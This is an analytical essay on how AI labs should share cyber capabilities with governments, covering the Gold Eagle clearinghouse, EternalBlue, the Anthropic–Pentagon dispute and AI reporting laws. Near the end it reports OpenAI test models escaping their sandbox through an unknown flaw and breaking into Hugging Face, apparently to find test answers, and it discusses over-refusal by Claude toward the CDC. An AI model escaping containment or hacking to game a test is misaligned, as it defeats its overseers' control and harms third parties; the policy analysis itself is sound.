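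In September 2026, *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) was still calling for changes to the VEP to deal with an expected surge in software flaws. Michael Daniel knew the process from inside, having been President Obama's cybersecurity adviser. The visible change that year was a new channel alongside the VEP. In July, the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that Executive Order 14409 had called for. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it, and companies take part voluntarily. It reports flaws to software makers through VINCE, a platform that belongs to a research institute at Carnegie Mellon University.

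Gold Eagle exists to get flaws repaired, so it looks like a better place than an intelligence agency to send the hospital flaw. However, the law firm Paul Hastings notes that the order had the Treasury consult the NSA's director in setting it up. The NSA also does defensive work, so this is not evidence of misuse. But a month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive found that the government had said very little about how the clearinghouse would work. Before reporting anything, a lab should ask for a written answer on whether NSA staff can see a report before the patch is out, and whether they may use what they see.

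*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, complained more broadly that the order requires the government to assess what models can do but sets no route for disclosing what they find. It added that the order's 30-day window makes it normal for labs to warn the government before they warn the defenders who have to fix the vulnerabilities. Both criticisms of the order seem right. Gold Eagle has since supplied part of a disclosure route, but a lab that uses it still goes through the government.

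### How the NSA lost EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. It let an attacker take over a machine across a network without the user clicking on anything. In May 2017 the Washington Post reported, citing former officials, that the agency had used it for more than five years to gather a remarkable amount of intelligence. Officials had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft, and decided to keep it secret.

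In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began advertising stolen NSA tools online. The agency came to believe that EternalBlue was among them and warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online. On 12 May attackers released WannaCry, which used EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypted their files and demanded payment. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

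WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted around a third of hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. The health department later estimated the cost to the National Health Service at £92 million. In June 2017 a second program, NotPetya, spread partly by using EternalBlue. Western governments attributed it to Russia's military, and the White House estimated the damage at $10 billion.

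The NSA's warning did a lot of good, because it gave everyone 59 days to install the patch before WannaCry arrived. Many hospitals still hadn't installed it by then. If the agency had told Microsoft when it first found the flaw, they would have had years. But the intelligence gained from the flaw may have prevented harm that nobody outside the agency knows about, so outsiders can't really say whether keeping it secret was a mistake. The agency did fail to guard it, however, so a lab could agree with everything the NSA wanted to do with an exploit and still have good reason not to hand one over.

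The theft embarrassed the government into more openness. The Washington Times (2017) linked the publication of the VEP charter that November to concern about lost hacking tools. Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, promised that the government would guard flaws as carefully as the military guards its weapons. But exploits are harder to guard than missiles, because a thief can copy one without removing the original, and the owner may not find out until someone advertises the copy.

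Gold Eagle creates a similar risk on the defensive side. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that a central store of unpatched flaws would let hackers "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". Tyler Fordham of Dark Wolf, a software security company, made the same point in TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan*. Keeping the store on a classified network would help less than one might hope. *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in June that tests with Mythos had found flaws in secret government systems too.

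How long a report sits in the store matters as much as how well the store is protected. Gold Eagle is preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, according to MeriTalk. Moussouris doubts that the Carnegie Mellon team has enough analysts, and without more money, reports could wait for weeks or months. CISA has lost more than 1,000 employees since the start of the Trump administration, according to Mother Jones. An office with the right motives can therefore still be a poor place to leave a secret. Labs have some bargaining power because the programme is voluntary. According to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, its success depends on whether companies trust it enough to share what they find, so companies can ask for shorter queues and stricter limits on access before sharing.

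### Whether law binds the government or only the company

Most of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) is policy rather than law. Andi Wilson, an analyst at the think tank New America, warned in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) that any administration could change it "with the stroke of a pen". Senators had introduced a bill that May to write the process into law. Congress has since required only that the intelligence agencies report on it and notify the intelligence committees if the policy changes. In *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2021), Kenway and Garcia still found too little accountability, transparency and public trust.

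This matters more when an administration wants to attack more often. Healey told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the default changing from disclosing flaws to keeping them unless there is a reason to disclose. A lab that shares a flaw because of the present charter is also relying on the next president to keep disclosure as the default.

China has a firm law on reporting security flaws, but it binds companies rather than the government. Since 1 September 2021, companies that make network products have had to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them. The rules also forbid giving details of an undisclosed flaw to any foreign organisation or individual other than the product's maker. Writing and distributing a patch usually takes far longer than 48 hours, so the ministry learns of most flaws while they can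 still be exploited.

*Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the ministry shares the reports with China's national cyber emergency team. That team's partners include an arm of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service, and others with past links to military hacking. Their access doesn't prove that spies used any particular report. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to a rise in zero-day attacks by Chinese state hackers, though it couldn't see inside the ministry either.

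The response to Log4Shell showed that the Chinese authorities expect companies to report flaws to them promptly. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found this severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that a great many programs use to keep logs. He reported it privately to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, as most security researchers would advise. In December Chinese media reported that the industry ministry had suspended its information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry. The penalty was mild, but the reason for it was clear to every other company in China. A lab that shares a flaw with a firm or office under such rules has to assume that it has also told that country's intelligence service.

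The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also compels reporting, but for more defensive reasons and with more safeguards. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that somebody is exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Both go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes them on to its counterparts in other member states where the product is sold.

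More than 50 security experts objected to the draft in an open letter in October 2023. They argued that it would give dozens of agencies a running list of unpatched flaws, that hackers would try to steal the list, and that some governments would be tempted to use it for surveillance. They wanted lawmakers either to delay reports until a patch existed or to ban the use of reports for intelligence or offensive purposes. Supporters of early reporting reasonably replied that attackers already have these flaws by definition, so the authorities give away less by sharing them, and that other potential victims need a warning. Under the final law, the national team that first receives a notice can also delay forwarding it on security grounds, including at the manufacturer's request.

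That answer addresses theft better than misuse. A flaw that one criminal gang is exploiting is still useful to an intelligence service that hadn't heard of it, and delay only reduces the number of people who might be tempted to use it. The reporting duty took effect on 11 September 2026, and a few months without a known incident wouldn't show that the reports are safe, given how the NSA's loss came to light. The lab in the example doesn't have to report a flaw in somebody else's operating system to Europe. But the system's maker would have to report it as soon as an attacker started using it, and the lab should expect the news to spread through European governments from then on.

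### Whether a government keeps its word

In 2014 researchers discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that protects web traffic. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years and had exploited it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied this, and revealed in its defence that a formal process existed for deciding whether to disclose flaws and was "biased toward responsibly disclosing such vulnerabilities". The office didn't mention that the agencies hadn't followed that process between 2010 and 2013. Daniel told Zero Day that the NSA had internally reviewed the flaws it found in those years, but that they weren't reaching the National Security Council.

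EternalBlue may be an example of this gap. If the NSA had used it for more than five years by 2017, it started in about 2011 or 2012, so the agency probably decided alone to keep the flaw secret. A rival agency with a defensive mission might have argued for telling Microsoft, but it would have had no chance to.

The record on reporting is no better. The intelligence office was supposed to publish figures for each year from 2018 on, but when Zero Day wrote about it, the office had released only those for 2023. The law also requires the number of disclosed flaws that were later patched, but the 2023 figures left it out because the agencies don't collect it. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the document, complained that the public can't see how often offensive agencies outvote defensive ones.

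Some of this looks like ordinary bureaucratic neglect, and none of it proves bad faith, but the effect on a lab is similar either way. More recently, the Pentagon appears to have retaliated against Anthropic over contract terms that the government had earlier accepted.

### Signs a developer can check

A lab can look for arrangements that make misuse harder, even though it can't inspect an agency's intentions. Probably the most useful arrangement is to separate the staff who repair software flaws from the staff who exploit them. Before reporting a flaw, the lab should ask who will read the report, whom they answer to, and whether a written rule bars them from passing it to colleagues who run attacks. Separate buildings and job titles offer little protection if both groups answer to the same director, who can waive the rule. CISA is better than the NSA on separation but worse on staffing,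 so the lab may have to choose which weakness to accept.

An audit is useful only if the auditor can count the right things. The only published appendix from the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) gives two important numbers but omits how many flaws the government withheld. A lab could ask an agency to record when it received each flaw, who opened the file, each use of the flaw, and when the maker learned of it. An inspector general or a cleared congressional committee could check those records without revealing the flaws to anyone else.

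Limiting the details to a list of named people helps with secrecy, and a shorter list is safer. Suppose each person with access has a 0.5% chance per year of leaking the exploit or having it stolen, independently of the others. With 20 people, the chance of at least one loss in a year is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%. With 200 people, it is 63%. The 0.5% is only an illustration, and the risks may not be independent, since one break-in at a shared server could expose everybody's copy at once. Still, wide offensive use makes an exploit harder to keep secret because the agency has to give it to more people.

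The best evidence that an agency will keep its promises is a record of keeping them when that meant giving up something valuable. Such cases are usually secret, so a lab will often have to rely on former officials and other companies, who may have reasons to flatter the agency or complain about it. A lab could also start by giving the agency a minor flaw and seeing whether it respects the agreed limits and date. This tests competence fairly well but restraint poorly, because no agency is tempted to hoard a flaw it doesn't want.

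### A company judging its own customer

The obvious objection is that the lab is judging a customer. It sees what the agency chooses to show it, mostly in meetings about contracts, and it earns money if it decides to trust the agency. Even when no contract is at stake, the lab may want a favour or fear punishment. According to The Next Web's *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws*, Anthropic agreed to join the government's clearinghouse just after a dispute with the same administration over export controls. The company may have thought the clearinghouse was a good idea, wanted to repair relations, or both, and outsiders have no way to tell.

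A developer can also be biased against a government. CPO Magazine noted that Anthropic remained on a federal blacklist while the NSA and CISA were reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in government code. A company in that position could easily come to distrust every official, including those who only want to patch their networks.

Labs already make these judgments at scale. ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* describes Project Glasswing, the programme behind Mythos's restricted release, as an attempt at a private-sector equities process. (Ben Buchanan, one of the speakers, advises Anthropic.) A private process has a real advantage over the government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) because it doesn't include intelligence agencies that want to keep flaws for their own use. But it also has no rival agencies to challenge its decisions, and no duty to report to Congress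 even the little that the VEP reports.

The objection shows that the lab shouldn't let its sales staff decide whether to trust an agency, but not that labs should trust governments by default. Handing over the exploit without asking questions is also a judgment about the customer, and a careless one. The lab could write down its tests before any negotiation begins, apply them equally to agencies that pay and agencies that don't, and have someone without a stake in the contract review the result. It can also limit the harm from misjudging an agency by making sure the maker of the hospital system is already working on a patch when the agency gets the details. A mistake would then do harm for a few weeks, whereas Microsoft's customers were exposed to EternalBlue for more than five years.

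## Supplying a capability for some purposes and refusing others

A lab can refuse an agency's request even when it trusts the agency completely. Suppose an intelligence agency asks to use the lab's model to check its own computers for the hospital flaw and others like it, and the lab agrees. A week later, the agency openly asks to use the same model to break into hospital networks abroad and read foreign officials' medical records. The agency hasn't lied or leaked anything, and the lab may expect it to keep its promises, but the lab can still refuse because it objects to this use of the model.

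A condition like this is a purpose limit. It differs from distrust, which is doubt about whether the agency will do what it says. A good record or an outside audit can reduce distrust, but neither would reduce the lab's objection over the medical records.

A purpose limit often depends on trust. If the lab can't see how the agency uses the model, the limit is only a promise, so it is most useful with an agency the lab already trusts. A lab that expects the agency to break that promise should withhold the model entirely.

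A limit on using the model also doesn't automatically cover what the model finds. The agency's computers may run the same operating system as the foreign hospitals' computers, so the agency could use a flaw found in its own machines to break into the hospitals'. The lab has to limit how the agency uses the results too, for example by requiring it to report every flaw to the software's maker within a week.

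### Ways to enforce a limit

The lab can write the limit into a contract, often by citing a usage policy that lists permitted and forbidden uses. It can train the model to refuse certain requests and add technical safeguards, such as filters that block requests or monitors that record them. It can also place its own staff alongside the users or threaten to cut off service. How well these measures work depends mostly on where the model runs.

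| Means | On the lab's own servers | On a classified network that the lab can't see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract terms and usage policy | The lab can check its logs for breaches | The lab relies on the agency's word |
| Trained refusals | The lab can adjust them when they go wrong | They stay in the model, but a user can disguise the purpose or the agency can demand a version that refuses less |
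| Filters and monitors | They can block a request or alert the lab | They work only if the agency runs them, and the lab may never see the results |
| Company staff on site | Seldom needed | They need clearances and see what the agency shows them |
| Cutting off service | Immediate | The lab can only decline to supply the next model |

Anthropic's work for the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, shows how little a company may control on such a network. The best account is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the two lawsuits that followed. The commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude has trained safeguards, live monitoring that can intervene, and a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, keeps a monitor that scores the risk of each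 request, but the monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the requests or the scores. Anthropic also can't alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The court concluded that the usage policy was a purely contractual limit.

Trained refusals apply wherever the model is deployed, but they are crude. The wording of a request doesn't always reveal its purpose, so a model will sometimes refuse a legitimate request and help with a prohibited one. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), possibly because questions about controlling a disease can look much like questions about spreading one. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but the government's lawyers later used the incident against the company.

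Lab staff on site can ask what a task is for, and no filter can reliably determine that. But if officers need the staff's permission before acting, the lab can veto operations, which few militaries would accept. Cutting off service stops the uses the lab objects to, but it also stops the network repairs the lab wanted to support.

For a classified network, an audit by an inspector general is probably the most useful addition, and the lab can ask for one before it signs.

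### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's limits before it objected to them. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon started using Claude Gov in March 2025. That July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the commercial one, and by January 2026 it permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose and strike a target without a human decision. While these limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

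In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every limit and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have broken a general rule.

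Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, traded draft clauses by email from December to March. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. CBS News reported that relations worsened after the military used Claude in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael later complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but the federal court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record showing what the executive's concern was. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

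Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

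Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal letter reached the company on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying the two sides were "very close".

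### Two courts and two statutes

The Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to go to two courts. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology to disrupt its use.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the section 3252 designation and the two public directives on 26 March. Lin (2026) added that the Pentagon could lawfully stop using Claude and move to other suppliers. In her final ruling on 27 August, she held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and had denied it a chance to respond. She also held that a company that openly insists on a contract term is not acting like a saboteur. By then the Pentagon no longer argued that Anthropic could interfere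 with Claude during an operation, but it still worried that the company might tamper with a future version.

In April, however, the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case went on. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

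In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped government users more than once. The argument over a military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would do what it needed. The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented and would have required malicious intent under this statute too, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

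The majority's evidence looks weak compared with the San Francisco record. The CDC had been using the commercial version of Claude, and the two limits in dispute were written promises that couldn't make Claude Gov refuse anything. But the majority had a point about training, because a buyer can't read a model's weights to see what it will refuse, and Anthropic could train the next version to refuse more. The Pentagon tests each model before installing it, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The court asked only whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable, and judges usually defer heavily to the military on that question.

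The two rulings can both stand because they apply different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Lin's injunction still blocks the section 3252 designation, while the Pentagon can use section 4713 to keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts. Other agencies can still buy from Anthropic, and some have used its Mythos model.

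On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample for such a prediction. No news of a decision had surfaced by December 2026.

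The Pentagon has not softened its position. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk and that its terms forbade "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of news coverage. Such terms would rule out much more than the two uses in the court record. He may have had Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms in mind, but the undisputed facts in a court ruling are better evidence of what the company refused than a television interview with its opponent.

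If a lab trains limits on Pentagon use into its model, the appeals court's reasoning now gives the Pentagon grounds to exclude the lab, even if its motives are good. If the lab relies on a contract instead, it can't enforce the limits on a classified network, and it may still lose the business.

### OpenAI's contract and the wish for fewer refusals

OpenAI also received a Pentagon agreement in 2025, worth up to $200 million over two years. It said its February 2026 deal for classified networks had much the same limits as Anthropic's. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was writing about a rival hours after Anthropic lost its own contract, so his opinion isn't strong evidence. But if the Pentagon followed Hegseth's January order, OpenAI's contract also permits any lawful use. Its limits would then add protection only if they forbid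 some lawful uses, and outsiders can't tell whether they do without the full text.

In one version of its contract with OpenAI, labelled P00003, the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to documents that The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). Trained refusals are the main restriction that stays with a model on a network the company can't see, so a lab that removed them would have to rely on the promises in the contract.

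OpenAI denies that it agreed to this. Its spokesman said the document seemed to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase, and that the executed contract doesn't contain it. The Pentagon also says the document was a draft. There is reason to doubt this, because The Intercept had requested only final contracts and nothing it received was labeled a draft. Both parties also signed a separate document on 6 February that indicates OpenAI accepted a version called P00003. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document with the phrase was the executed contract, but withdrew the confirmation hours later and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

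The documents show fairly clearly that the Pentagon asked for fewer refusals, but not whether OpenAI agreed. The request may have been ordinary. An army doctor who treats nerve gas casualties needs a model that will discuss nerve gas, and a commercial model might refuse. A lab could meet that need by removing refusals for named tasks and testing the result, but meeting a general demand for few refusals would also remove those that protect people outside the military.

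### A missile heading for the United States

The Pentagon's example of an incoming missile is a good test of its claim that a supplier's limit could hinder the military in an emergency.

Anthropic's limits probably would not have applied. Claude might help track the missile, estimate where it will land and set out the options for an officer, who decides what to do. None of this is surveillance of Americans or an autonomous weapon. An interceptor that fired automatically would be a harder case, but "lethal autonomous warfare" may not cover shooting at a missile with nobody aboard. The contract should settle this in advance, so that an officer with a few minutes to act doesn't have to interpret the phrase.

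Even if the limit did apply, a contract term wouldn't stop the officer from using the model, and lawyers could argue about it afterwards. A trained refusal is more dangerous because it takes effect at once. Suppose responding to the missile takes 50 requests, and the model wrongly refuses one request in a thousand. If the refusals are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. That is a serious risk, even though the model usually works, and it gives the Pentagon a reason to test the model on many simulated attacks before relying on it.

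Making a government wait for permission would be worse still. Michael said in a declaration in the lawsuit that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. The Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is accurate, Anthropic's offer was a poor one, because nobody should have to phone a supplier while a missile is in the air. Anthropic could have written the exception into the contract instead.

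The example is therefore a strong argument against untested refusals and last-minute permissions, but a weak one against the two limits Anthropic wanted in its contract. Michael's worry about depending on a restricted model is more persuasive, and it also applies to a model that makes mistakes. A military that can't defend itself without one company's model needs a second supplier or a way to work without the model, whatever the contract permits.

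Anthropic's concern about reliability matters once no officer is involved. A model that mistakes a satellite launch for an attack and can respond on its own could start the war it was supposed to help prevent. Speed is an argument for automation, but it also leaves less time to catch such an error.

### Surveillance that is lawful but new

Suppose a defence agency buys phone location records from a data broker. The agency asks the model to identify everyone who attended any of a hundred protests, and list where they live and whom they meet. No law clearly forbids this, because of the gap Ball described.

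Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the agency's lawyers approve the request and the lab has no further say. That leaves the decision with officials who answer to courts and Congress, which is an advantage when someone can review their decisions. But the people in those records won't learn that a model has profiled them, so they are unlikely to sue. The Pentagon's position is that legality is the user's responsibility, which is much less reassuring here than in a missile attack, which the whole country would notice.

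Amodei told Michael that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". This seems right for the protest example, because such surveillance would once have cost too much to attempt. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

But a ban on "mass surveillance" is hard to apply. It would cover following a whole city but not watching ten suspects under warrants. It's less clear whether it would cover an analyst who sweeps in thousands of innocent Americans while tracing a foreign spy's contacts. The parties also shouldn't define surveillance by existing law, because the definition might then exclude the purchased records and the limit would forbid nothing new. A better clause would describe the forbidden conduct, such as building profiles of people in the United States whom the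 agency doesn't individually suspect of anything. It could lapse once Congress passes a law on the practice.

Anthropic has the better argument in this example, but it would have trouble enforcing the clause because on a classified network it would never see the request about the protests. The clause could still help an employee who objected to the task or an inspector general who later discovered it, because either could point to a written rule the agency had accepted.

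### Refusals that better testing could end

Anthropic gave two kinds of reasons for its limits. In January Amodei wrote to Michael that the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company wasn't second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise. In the lawsuit, Anthropic said that giving up the limits would betray its founding purpose. Both reasons can be sincere, but further testing can resolve only the first.

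If a lab refuses because its model is unreliable, it should say which failures worry it and what result would change its mind. Suppose the lab and the Pentagon agree that a weapon may misidentify its target at most once in 10,000 attempts. About 30,000 trials without an error would establish this with 95% confidence, because a system that failed once in 10,000 would have only a 5% chance of passing them all (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A simulator could run that many trials fairly quickly, but it is much harder to make them resemble a war, in which the enemy is trying to fool the system. The Pentagon would also have to repeat the trials for each new model, since Anthropic can't simply update a deployed model and instead replaces it with a newly trained one.

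The Pentagon might answer that a buyer is free to accept the risk of an imperfect product. That is reasonable when the danger falls on its own operations, but civilians whom the weapon mistakes for soldiers haven't accepted that risk. The lab therefore has good reason to withhold the model until it passes. If unreliability was the lab's only stated reason for refusing, it should then supply the model.

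Mass surveillance is different because a better model makes it worse. Testing might show that Claude no longer collects more than its user intended, which would resolve Anthropic's practical concern. But a more accurate model could also track more people at lower cost, which would strengthen the objection on principle. That objection would end only if the law changed or the company changed its view of what is right.

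The lab in the hospital example should be equally clear about its reasons. It could truthfully tell the agency that its model isn't safe to use on foreign hospital networks because it might crash equipment that keeps patients alive. Six months later that might no longer be true. If the lab would refuse to help break into hospitals even if the model were safe, it should say so at the start. Otherwise the agency may spend months on tests that can't change the lab's answer, and it would then have good reason to doubt the lab's next warning about what a model can't safely do.

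## Reporting planned deployments and incidents to government

A lab that refuses to give a government a dangerous capability still has to decide what to tell governments about its own plans and accidents. A few laws now govern part of this decision, but they mostly cover accidents that have already hurt people and leave the lab fairly free to choose what it says about a model it intends to use.

### What the law requires

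The first American law on the subject was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) contains the act's reporting rules, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, lists the penalties. Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

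The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets deadlines for the incident reports. In the United States, the only federal arrangement is the voluntary early access in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026.

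| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Covers internal use? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | Yes |
| SB 53 | The lab assesses catastrophic risk from its own use of a model | The same office | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the lab sets | $1 million per violation | Yes, and nothing else |
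| SB 53 | Release of a new model | The public | By the release date | $1 million per violation | No |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Yes |
| RAISE Act | The lab assesses catastrophic risk from its own use of a model | The same office | Every three months, or another schedule that the office accepts | As above | Yes, and nothing else |
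| RAISE Act | Release of a new model | The public | Before release | As above | No |
| EU AI Act | Training passes 10²⁵ operations, or the lab learns that it will | European Commission | Two weeks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Partly, since notice can fall due before release |
| EU AI Act and code | Serious incident | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | As above | Doubtful if the lab never markets the model |
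| EU code | Release of a new model | AI Office | By the release date | As above, through the Act | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | The lab volunteers a covered model | US federal government | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it | None | No |

None of these rules would require the lab in the hospital example to report the flaw the day it found it. If the lab had assessed whether its own use of the model could cause a catastrophe, it would send California a summary within about three months. When it released the model, the lab would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments, but it could leave out anything that endangered public safety or national security. A lab that had signed the European code would also send the AI Office a fuller report.

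The incident rules cover less than the term "critical safety incident" suggests. In both states, the term applies only if someone was killed or injured after a theft of the model's weights or a loss of control, if a catastrophe happened, or if the model deceived its own developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

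The best-known AI accident of 2026 probably fell outside this definition. In July, OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack, with their safety filters switched off. The models were in a sandbox, a test environment whose only outside link was a service that fetched software packages. They found an unknown flaw in that service, reached a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own testing.

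KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that OpenAI didn't have to tell the state about the incident, and that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. OpenAI probably didn't have to report it, but the exclusion is narrower than the article suggests. It applies only to the clause on deception, and only when the evaluation was designed to bring out deception, whereas OpenAI's was designed to bring out hacking. A simpler reason the incident wasn't reportable is that nobody died or was hurt, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. A lawyer could still argue that models which escaped a sandbox had deceived OpenAI. New York has the same exclusion, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* sets out, so its shorter reporting deadline wouldn't have helped. OpenAI did talk to law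 enforcement and other authorities, according to a spokesperson.

SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a secrecy clause in a defence agreement could override the duty to report to California. And its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, an exclusion that would presumably cover most military uses of a model.

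Enforcement depends on the state learning of violations. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An early case partly supports this. A watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, OpenAI disputed the claim, and the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it couldn't confirm whether it was investigating. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading labs. A lab that reports therefore does so mostly because it wants to, or because it fears the publicity if it doesn't.

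### When "deployment" means only release

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A lab could therefore let thousands of its own staff use a model every day for a year without legally deploying it. California's legislators addressed this by requiring separate reports on internal use. A lab's private promise to report deployments to a government may not cover internal use.

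*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional but detailed forecast, describes a leading American company that has promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but takes this to mean external deployment only. By the spring of 2027, its best models are speeding up its own research. The White House is following closely, but the British government knows nothing about these models. The allies learn about them from a press leak in October, and are furious that the company had been showing them obsolete models.

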